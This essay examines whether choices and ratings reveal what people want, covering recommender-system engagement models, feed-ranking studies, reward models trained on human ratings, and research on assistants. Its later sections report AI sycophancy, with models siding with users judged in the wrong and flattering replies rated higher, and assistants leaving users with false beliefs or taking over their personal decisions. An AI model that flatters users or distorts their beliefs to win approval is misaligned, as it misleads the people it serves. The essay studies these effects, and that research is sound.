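Sugden avoids deciding between a person's preferences by valuing opportunity, meaning people's freedom to choose for themselves. Traditional welfare economists advise an imaginary planner who wants to make people better off, but Sugden thinks they should address citizens instead. Citizens may know that their choices depend on things like where the cake is placed and still want public officials to respect those choices.

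By this standard, it is good that the viewer can either watch or sleep, whichever she does. This seems a reasonable guide for someone designing public institutions, but neither she nor a friend advising her can use it to work out which would be better for her. It also has to be applied carefully to temptation, because someone who chooses a restaurant for its lack of hamburgers doesn't regard a longer menu as a benefit. Supporters of Sugden's approach could say that the choice of restaurant is itself an opportunity, but they then have to decide whether people should also have the opportunity to take options away from their later selves.

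### Could second-order preferences identify mistakes?

A survey of second-order preferences may not reliably show which choices were mistakes. If the viewer wishes she didn't want the episode, that suggests watching it was a mistake. By the same reasoning, the man on holiday was mistaken to watch his trashy series, but he probably wasn't. The survey also wouldn't show anything wrong with the diner's second helping, although he took it against his own judgment.

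Asking people whether they stand by what they did would be more direct. Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, proposes using *confirmed choices* as a guide to welfare, meaning choices that people say, at the time of the evaluation, they would want themselves to repeat. The man on holiday would presumably confirm his choice, whatever he thought of his taste, and the diner might not. But the viewer's answer might depend on whether she was asked at midnight or when her alarm went off.

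Second-order preferences would be more useful if they stayed the same when first-order choices changed. Suppose someone asked the viewer at noon, at midnight and the next morning which desire she wanted to act on, and she always said the desire for sleep. Bernheim and Rangel trust comparisons that hold under all conditions, and for a similar reason her answers would be good evidence that she regarded watching as a failure. They wouldn't prove that watching was bad for her, since her wish might come from an unexamined belief that enjoying television is shameful. If her answers changed with the time of day, they would only add another conflict to the one between her choices.

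### From her good to someone else's decision

Even if sleep would clearly have been better for the viewer, her partner may still have no right to make that choice for her by switching off the television. Hausman, for example, accepts purified preferences as a measure of welfare but has serious reservations about nudges. He and Brynn Welch argue that rational persuasion leaves people in control of their choices, while exploiting flaws in their thinking reduces that control, even when it benefits them.

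Thaler and Sunstein respond that influence is sometimes unavoidable. The cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter, and she can't simply follow her customers' preferences if these depend on where she puts the food. She might as well put the fruit there. This is a good argument for displays, and for a streaming service that must decide whether the next episode starts automatically. It doesn't justify removing the cake, which the director doesn't have to do.

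In *Behavioral welfare economics*, Sunstein proposes that regulators should normally respect people's choices about their own lives if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from behavioural biases. Regulators could still depart from this presumption for the sake of people's welfare. If present bias counts as one of these biases, the presumption might never apply at midnight, so the proposal would give the viewer little protection.

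Some interventions aim only to help people achieve their own ends, an approach that Thoma's 2024 article calls *means paternalism*. Showing a household the cheapest electricity tariff is an easy case. The viewer's partner faces a harder one because the viewer wants both rest and entertainment, and he would have to decide how much each should matter to her. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* contrasts such cases with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child wants the chocolate and would enjoy it, so the parent overrules her without claiming to correct a mistake, whereas calling an adult's choice a mistake can make overruling her look like mere assistance.

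It matters whether she has asked for help. If the viewer gives her partner the remote control at nine and tells him not to return it before morning, then when he refuses to hand it over at midnight he is relying on her own decision, not just his opinion of what is good for her. A midwife who refused an epidural because the woman had earlier resolved not to have one could offer the same defence, but it would be a poor one, because the woman would be left in severe pain by a resolution she made before she knew what it felt like. The viewer only has to wait until the next day to watch the episode.

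## What does a system learn when it learns from behaviour?

The viewer's partner can ask her what she wants, but a streaming service or social media platform usually has only a record of what she did: what she clicked on, how long she watched and when she left. Its *recommender system*, the software that chooses what to show each user, uses such records to predict which items will keep her engaged, and puts those first. This treats engagement as a revealed preference, on the assumption that if she watched something, she wanted to.

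Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that these results would persist even if a platform cared only about making its users happy, though many people blame advertising, which rewards platforms for holding attention. They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may refill it, thinking the guest loves crisps, while the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

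### An impulsive system and a forward-looking one

In the model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as short videos, one at a time. Her impulsive side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call system 1, reacts only to the item in front of her. System 2 looks ahead, like the planner in Shefrin and Thaler's model, but controls her choice only when system 1 isn't engaged. Four numbers describe her situation:

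- ***p*, the pull towards one more item.** This is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, she goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- ***q*, how long her interest lasts.** This is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- ***v*, the value of an item.** This is what an item is worth to system 2, on average, while her interest lasts.
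- ***W*, the value of her time elsewhere.** This is what she gives up by watching one more item.

Her session has two phases. While her interest lasts, she gains *v* − *W* from each item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Once her interest ends, she would like to leave, but she keeps watching until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing in return. Adding the two phases together gives:

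Expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 also decides whether she opens the app. She knows what to expect from a typical visit, so she stays away if her expected utility is negative.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 2 and *q* is 0.8. Her interest then lasts for five items on average, and she gains 1 from each. The table shows the effect of increasing only the pull.

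| Pull (*p*) | Her utility | Items per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 9 |
| 5/6 | 0 | 10 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0, because she quits |

If the platform raised *p* gradually, it would see her sessions double in length, and then she would suddenly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why some of a service's heaviest users go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts. They also prove that when only the pull can change, the content that maximises session length always gives the user a utility of zero. As long as she still gains something from visiting, the platform can lengthen her sessions by raising *p* further.

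### Longer sessions for opposite reasons

Now suppose the platform makes its content more interesting instead. The pull stays at zero, but *q* rises from 0.8 to 8/9, so her interest lasts for nine items and her utility is 9. Her sessions are as long as they were when *p* was 0.8 and her utility was 1. In both cases they grow from five items to nine, so the platform can't tell from session length alone whether her visit has nearly doubled in value or lost most of its value.

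Good intentions don't solve this problem, because the platform lacks information. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an independent browser plugin that re-ranked her feed on her behalf would have the same problem if it had data only on what she had engaged with.

A stronger pull isn't always bad for her, since videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* is 2 + *p*, with *W* and *q* as before. Raising *p* from 0 to about 0.55 then increases her utility from 5 to about 6.5. Beyond that point her utility falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9 and her sessions last more than fourteen items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her utility only until *p* reaches about 0.55.

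Engagement can also mislead when there is no pull. Someone who wants to fix a tap might learn everything she needs from one video worth 4, for a net gain of 3. If the platform instead offers her a series of ten videos worth 1.2 each, she gains only 2 but stays ten times as long. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can fail to be the best for the user only if it has a stronger pull or if it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item. If no content has much pull and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly as good for her as maximising her utility.

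Other data could help a platform tell these situations apart. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably hard to stop using once someone starts. The platform could also interrupt the feed to suggest a break. People who were still interested would continue, and anyone who had kept going only because the feed did would have a chance to leave.

### Whose preference the model counts

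Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences, so their model gives no weight to anything system 1 enjoys. Once the user's interest has ended, each further video counts as a pure loss, even if it makes her laugh. If that laughter were worth 1 to her and counted towards her good, her utility would stay at 5 however strong system 1's pull. So anyone who uses the model to show that a feed harms people has already decided which of their preferences count.

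The model also assumes that the user is sophisticated, in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense. A naive user, who underestimates the pull, might keep returning when *p* is above 5/6 and be worse off each time. The platform would then get no warning from a sudden departure.

Two further assumptions are that the mix of content stays the same and that people don't form habits. Real feeds change in response to what people do, and phone use seemed to be partly a habit in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment. The numbers above are therefore illustrations, not estimates for any real service. The point about session length doesn't depend on these numbers, since it needs only one pair of cases that look the same to the platform but differ for the user.

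### What it costs to steer a feed

Because feeds respond to behaviour, a user could try to improve her feed by ignoring items she would enjoy in the moment. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worth the effort. In its model, the user's system 2 decides whether to start on a recommended item, her system 1 determines how long she stays with it, and the algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will engage her longest.

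One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She listens to the singer for longer than she listens to calm music, so the algorithm recommends the singer. To change this, she has to reject the singer's songs when they are recommended, and she gets nothing from a recommendation she rejects.

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer is worth 8. If she always accepts the singer, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses once and the algorithm then switches to calm music for good, she gets nothing the first time and 10 every time after that. Over *n* recommendations, refusing is better if 10(*n* − 1) is more than 8*n*, which means that *n* must be more than 5. In general, she must look further ahead than

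r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

recommendations, where r(b) is the value of the content she would rather have and r(a) is the value of the tempting content. If the singer were worth 9, she would have to look more than ten recommendations ahead, though she would also lose less by not bothering. If she doesn't look far enough ahead, she accepts the singer every time, and her behaviour looks just like that of someone who wants nothing else.

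This threshold applies when other people's listening has led the algorithm to favour the singer by default. If enough users want calm music at work, she can steer the algorithm more easily.

A button for showing disinterest would also help, even if it were slightly annoying to use. Suppose pressing it lowers her payoff by 1, and she normally listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. Shirali shows that she could then press the button and still accept nearly half of the singer's songs while the algorithm learned what she wanted. The first recommendation would be worth about 3 to her instead of nothing, and she would need to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of 5.

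These results assume an algorithm with an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, which lets it interpret every refusal correctly. Users of real services can't rely on this. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), a study of news feeds, describes a participant who had liked a single post about a conspiracy theory and then received many similar posts.

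### A minute of scrolling and ten coins

Kim and colleagues compared what young American adults did in a feed with what they said they wanted from one. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them by how much they would like to see similar content in an ideal feed. The researchers judged source quality largely by ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses how reliable news outlets are. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but they didn't engage with those sources any more than with low-quality ones.

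The final sample was only 20 people, and it can't show how common this gap is. The researchers wanted to interview people whose choices and answers differed, so they left out four who showed no gap. Their criterion was also easy to meet. They counted someone as having a gap if she reacted to low-quality news while scrolling and then gave that kind of content no more than one coin. With ten coins to divide among eight posts, at least three posts had to receive one coin or none.

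In the interviews, participants chose from fifteen posts to build a feed for an imaginary person. Most favoured trustworthy sources and a balance of political views, and were more satisfied with the result than with a feed ranked by engagement. Four participants built feeds close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they were thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable.

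Kim and colleagues used imaginary people to reduce the pressure on participants to give respectable answers about themselves. But a person may think a stranger should read fact-checks and, even on reflection, still want gossip herself. The coins are better evidence of what participants wanted for themselves, although they too measure a first-order preference about content. Nobody asked participants whether they wished they found the low-quality posts less interesting.

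### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown the user, and the other was the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see others like them.

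The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. People still wanted to see the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political choices less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. That extra time was at best weak evidence that people preferred what they saw, and for political tweets it suggested the wrong preference.

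Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so people's stated preferences also favoured their own group. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. People might welcome civil posts from their opponents if their feeds contained more of them.

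How researchers ask about preferences also affects the results. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview with them 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. When participants instead described what they wanted on a structured form, they preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28% of the time, a difference too small to show a real preference.

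Different kinds of engagement may also reveal different things. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They compared the values people said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values a language model identified in posts. People's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from the accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts.

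Likes and reposts agreed fairly well with people's stated values. Replies agreed with those values much less, and for Democrats the relationship was slightly negative, perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. Code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post might therefore receive more posts like it and argue with those too. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly, and their records of individual engagement came from only 149 people. The mismatch was far smaller for Republicans than for Democrats, and a second study found a slight match for Republicans.

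### When engagement and satisfaction agree

In other settings, learning from behaviour seems to serve people well. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings made consumers substantially better off than a single list of bestsellers did, although some gained more than others. The researchers measured this by consumer surplus, the value people get from purchases beyond what they pay. Economists usually estimate that value from choices, so the estimate may not account for purchases that people later regret. But a shopper who quickly finds the kettle she was looking for has probably benefited.

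People's survey answers can also agree with their long-term behaviour. Some platforms ask users about individual posts and train models to predict the answers. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms reported that the predictions of at least one such model correlated with whether people kept using the service over the long term. Other surveys showed no such link, and there was no clear public evidence on the question. The favourable reports fit the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a feed can lengthen a session by wasting the user's time but loses the user if it wastes too much.

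Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) reported more mixed results from a field experiment in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 American election, and tested five rankings designed mostly to reduce hostility between political parties. On average, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X.

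The rise in time spent on X suggests that its usual ranking wasn't even maximising that. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, so the extra time is poor evidence that they liked their new feeds. All these effects were small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

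In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried something like the suggested break. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Between one and five in the morning, it ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

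During the week of the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group with the boosted reminders, and total use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign, although most people had received no boosted reminder and the rest had received only one.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. It rarely offered them any, so it had little evidence that they would watch. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the system then recommended more celebrity entertainment. On this account, the campaign corrected an error and brought users' feeds closer to what they had wanted all along.

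The model by Kleinberg and colleagues allows a less flattering explanation. Celebrity videos may be harder to resist than whatever they replaced, and the system may have become better at keeping people awake without giving them anything they valued more. Longer viewing at three in the morning fits both explanations. To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed to know whether users were glad to have stayed up, but their data covered only what people watched and for how long.

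## What do people's ratings of AI answers record?

The developer of an AI assistant can ask people to rate its answers instead of relying on what they click or watch. It can show people two answers and have them pick the better one, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a conversation. A rating seems closer to a judgment than a click does, because the person has to evaluate what she has read. But she usually gives it on the spot, so it is also a momentary choice, and she might rate the same answer differently the next morning.

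### How ratings train an assistant

An assistant starts as a language model, a program trained to predict text using a very large collection of writing. Its developer then collects human feedback by having many people compare answers. Suppose the midnight viewer asks the assistant whether one more episode would do any harm. Answer A tells her that she has earned it, and answer B reminds her that she has to get up at six. She picks the one she prefers.

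From these choices the developer trains a *reward model* (or *preference model*), a second program that gives every answer a score. A common method uses a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that it produces answers with higher scores. Developers now also use training data that models generate from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central part, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

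A simple reward model of this kind receives only the question and the answers as input. Suppose the viewer always picks B at noon and A at midnight. If she makes equally many choices at each time, the formula fits them best by giving both answers the same score, as if she were indifferent, even though she has a preference at both times. If she makes three-quarters of her choices at midnight, A's score is about 1.1 higher. Training therefore favours whichever preference she has when she uses the assistant most.

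Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind the usual practice: people have a preference about each answer, the rating captures that preference, and combining many ratings recovers the truth when people disagree. A developer who hopes that highly rated answers will be good for people must also assume that what people prefer in the moment counts towards their good.

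### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

To test whether people have preferences about the answers they rate, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries talked to AI models in late 2023 and scored the answers out of 100. The researchers looked for cases where one person had scored identical answers to the same message at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and sorted them by what they judged had gone wrong.

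| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person had no preference to report | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| The person made up a preference on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| The person misread the answer or the task | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the question got 47 and 1 |
| The person had a real but unsettled view | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good got 63 and 85 |

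Most of these cases fit the lack of a settled preference, one of the five ways a choice can differ from what a person wants. The four misreadings fit another, mistakes of fact. The researchers chose the 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the table can't show how common such conflicts are. In a wider set of 683 closely matching pairs, the same person's scores differed by 15 points or more in about 20%. The inconsistency looks worse when counted by person, since the typical participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs she had rated. But the researchers matched pairs by how similar the messages were, and the answers often differed, so people may have had good reason for some of the differences in score. Inconsistent opinions about a greeting also hardly matter.

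Judgments of harm matter more, because developers use them to decide what an assistant should refuse. Ghafouri and colleagues took these judgments from a second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. *PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced the dataset, acknowledges that the raters were all based in the United States and judged requests in English rather than a model's answers.

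The most striking figure comes from dividing these raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether a request was harmful. Leaving out the less consistent half changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters also saw more harm, by about 13 points on average, so errors by the others would not simply cancel out. (Leaving out half the raters would move the overall average by only about half that much.)

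This result depends on how the researchers measured consistency. They compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. But requests on the same theme are not equally harmful. Someone who gives 20 to a question about hiding a phone number and 95 to a request for help with stalking can tell the two apart, yet she looks less consistent than someone who gives both 100. The filter may therefore remove some of the more discerning raters, which would help explain why the remaining ones see more harm. Some verdicts would also change however the raters were divided. The paper's appendix counts 17 requests whose verdict changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half.

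Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They accept that a reward model can already handle inconsistency when people are weighing real considerations. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of situations then has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula can represent. But the same 75% could come from people who have no opinion and are swayed by the wording of the question, and then the model learns something about the wording. Inattention doesn't seem to explain all the conflicts, since they varied with the content and also appeared among people who had passed attention checks.

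### Do people reward what they say they want?

Before rating any answers, PRISM participants also stated how important it was that an AI should be, for example, factual, creative, safe or helpful. They then typically held six conversations, and up to four of 21 models answered the opening message of each. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these priorities with the scores that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 answers. It compared only answers to the same message, so differences between topics or between generous and severe raters could not distort the results.

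Length, which was not in the survey, was the feature most strongly linked to a high score. An answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher. Scores were also 3.7 points higher for closeness to the topic of the message and 1.9 points higher for lists and headings, but 2.1 points lower for refusals and disclaimers. The researchers also chose a measurable feature to represent each quality in the survey, such as the density of numbers and names for being factual. On average, people who cared more about a quality did not reward its feature detectably more.

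Chen and colleagues show that this apparently wide gap between stated and revealed preferences depends heavily on the measurements. When they replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of how factual, creative or safe each model was, people who cared more about a quality did give higher scores to models that others had found strong in it. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also later rewarded length less. So the participants seem to have had some insight into what they wanted, and counting numbers and names was a poor way to detect it.

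Length may have mattered because long answers seemed more informative. Participants saw them as more factual and as covering more points of view. They may have been right, in which case there is no gap between what they wanted and what they rated highly, or they may have made a factual mistake about how much the answers contained. The data can't settle this because nobody independently checked which answers were accurate. The typical answer was also only 57 words long, and at that length another sentence may well have been useful, so the ratings are weak evidence that people want essay-length answers from today's assistants.

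The ratings also revealed less about individuals than about people in general. A model of everyone's ratings ranked pairs of unseen answers correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding the most helpful personal information raised this by only 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11. People differed in how much they valued length, but six conversations were too few to measure one person's taste reliably.

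### Answers that take the user's side

Answers that agree too readily with users can do more harm than answers that are too long. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with users more than is warranted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

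The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined they were in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a supportive or a critical model.

| Effect of the supportive replies, compared with the critical ones | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
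|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and those who got them were about 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

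In the imagined disputes, the high ratings for the supportive reply fit the pattern of a mistake of fact, at least by the judgment of the crowd, because the reply left participants with a less accurate idea of how they had behaved. The real conflicts are harder to interpret because nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants had presumably been treated badly, and the critical model's replies may have led them to apologize when they didn't owe an apology. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences between the supportive and critical conditions therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism.

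The experiments varied the replies people received, not how developers had trained the models. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science*, therefore goes slightly too far when it accepts that they establish a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave.

Each participant in these experiments saw only one kind of reply, so a higher rating doesn't prove that they would have chosen that kind over the other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a more direct test. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 500 people chose which one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another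 AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

Many people who prefer a sycophantic assistant may know that it is sycophantic. Someone who has had a terrible day may want sympathy and still want it after thinking it over. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants had little trouble telling very sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones when asked. But flattery about one's own quarrel may be harder to spot. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the supportive models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

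Users disagree about sycophancy in AI answers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT. Some people valued its support and compared it to therapy. Others lost confidence in their own work when they realised that the praise had not been a real assessment. Both groups might have given the same answer a thumbs up before the second group realised this.

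Higher ratings for flattery don't necessarily produce more flattering assistants. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human comparisons, accounting for whether agreement was justified in each case. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating, ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where the user deserved agreement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time among the models it compared. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined over successive versions of its Claude models but has not disappeared. Ratings seem to encourage flattery in some kinds of conversation, but developers can apparently reduce this effect.

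### How ratings change with experience

A developer who collects ratings after a single conversation learns how people react to something new. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British participants talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted one model's internal calculations to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups should reflect the AI's manner and not the kind of person who seeks out a warm one.

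After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the ones that avoided relationships. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because participants had tired slightly of the relationship-seeking versions and liked the others more than they had at first. The most popular version was moderately warm, and the warmest put people off.

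This change over time isn't time inconsistency in the strict sense, because participants had learned what the AI was like to use regularly. It is closer to a mistake of fact, and the developer may be the one making it. A participant who calls an AI engaging on the first day can be right about that day, but it is a mistake to treat her rating as a forecast of how engaging she will find the AI a month later.

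Participants grew more attached to the warm versions even as they found them less appealing. Each week, they reported how sad they felt when conversations ended. The warm versions caused more sadness, by about 6 points overall, and a faster increase over time, though most of the increase came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. People who had used a warm version were also keener to seek AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had used a cold one.

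Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people coming to want the AI more while liking it less, which resembles Berridge's account of cues and rewards. They found this combination in 23.0% of participants. That is less than the roughly 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, since about 68% of participants came to want the AI more and about 41% came to like it less. The comparison between versions is better evidence than this overall figure. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For people who also talked about emotional matters instead of politics, about one more in every 11 did.

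Sadness at a goodbye is also an imperfect measure of what a person wants. Someone can be sorry to leave a job she found increasingly dull and have no urge to go back.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, examined how people rated conversations with an AI when they had acted on what it told them. The researchers used more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They had another model classify the conversations by three risks: that the user might come to believe something false, let the assistant make moral judgments for her, or let it take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. They also used the model to look for signs that any of these had actually happened.

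| What might happen to the user | Approval when the risk was moderate or severe | Approval when there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| She adopts false beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| She makes value judgments that are not her own | Above average | Below average |
| She acts against her own values | Above average | Below average |

Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back upset, writing things like "it wasn't me". They may have approved of the draft when they first read it. The recipient's reaction often changed their minds, so they seem to have misjudged how the recipient would take the message or how they would feel about having sent it.

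However, the fall in approval is partly due to the method. The classifier often recognised such cases because the user expressed regret, and people who express regret in a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. Someone who sent Claude's draft, was pleased with the result and never mentioned it again would not be counted. The result therefore shows that some people regret what they approved of, but it doesn't measure how many.

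The finding about false beliefs is more troubling. If an assistant has convinced someone that her colleagues are spying on her, she has no reason to press thumbs down, because as far as she knows, the assistant has helped her. Asking her again a month later wouldn't reveal the mistake unless she had discovered it by then, and in the researchers' summaries, most people in this position kept their false beliefs.

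The data have other limits. People who press the rating buttons may not be typical users. They rate whole conversations, so the ratings don't show which answer they approved of or whether they would have preferred a more cautious one. The risks are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

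This approval didn't fully carry over into a reward model. Sharma and colleagues used a model to help write 360 prompts inviting answers that would take over the user's judgment, and generated 32 answers to each. They selected among these answers with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The selection barely changed the proportion of answers that took over the user's judgment, so the preference model did little either to favour such answers, as users seemed to, or to screen them out.

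### Do people want to defer?

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high approval might reflect a weakness in short-term ratings, but "could also reflect a robust human desire to defer." Anthropic likewise notes that users in these conversations actively asked Claude what to do, whether they were in the wrong and what to write, and usually accepted the answer.

People often defer without regretting it, for instance to doctors and mechanics. A divorced man who knows he writes badly when angry might have a policy, in Bratman's sense, of letting someone calmer word his messages to his former wife. If he lets Claude do it, his thumbs up records a preference he holds on reflection. An assistant that kept asking him to explore his values would only get in his way. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference isn't harmful in itself, but say it becomes harmful when it leaves people with false beliefs,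 or with judgments and actions that conflict with their own values.

Another man might send the same requests but wish he could manage without help. He presses thumbs up because he is relieved to have the message written, but he dislikes how much he needs that relief. This would be a second-order conflict, but his rating would look the same as the rating from the man with the policy.

None of these five studies measured a second-order preference directly. Participants in PRISM said what they wanted an AI to be like, which is a preference about answers. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would use the model again, and Kirk and colleagues asked participants how sad they felt and whether they would seek AI companionship. Regret over sending a message isn't a second-order preference either, because someone can regret it without wishing she were less inclined to ask for help. Nobody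 asked participants whether they wished they enjoyed agreement less, or whether they wanted to rate answers by how much they liked them.

Akrasia is just as hard to find in these data, because a researcher would need to know that someone thought the blunt answer was better and freely chose the flattering one anyway. The studies also can't show time inconsistency, because nobody asked people to rank the same answers both in advance and at the time. The evidence is therefore mostly about people who had no settled opinion, or who were mistaken about an answer or its effects. That may be only because these are the cases researchers can look for in a set of ratings.

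### Where ratings are reliable

Ghafouri and colleagues think many ratings do reflect real preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better than another. They expect ratings to work well when people agree on what they are judging, already have stable views about it, and can express those views in the task. Signs of a real preference are that someone gives the same rating on another day or to a reworded version, and acts in line with it. A cook's rating of a recipe they have just made would probably pass these tests, as would a programmer's rating of code they have run.

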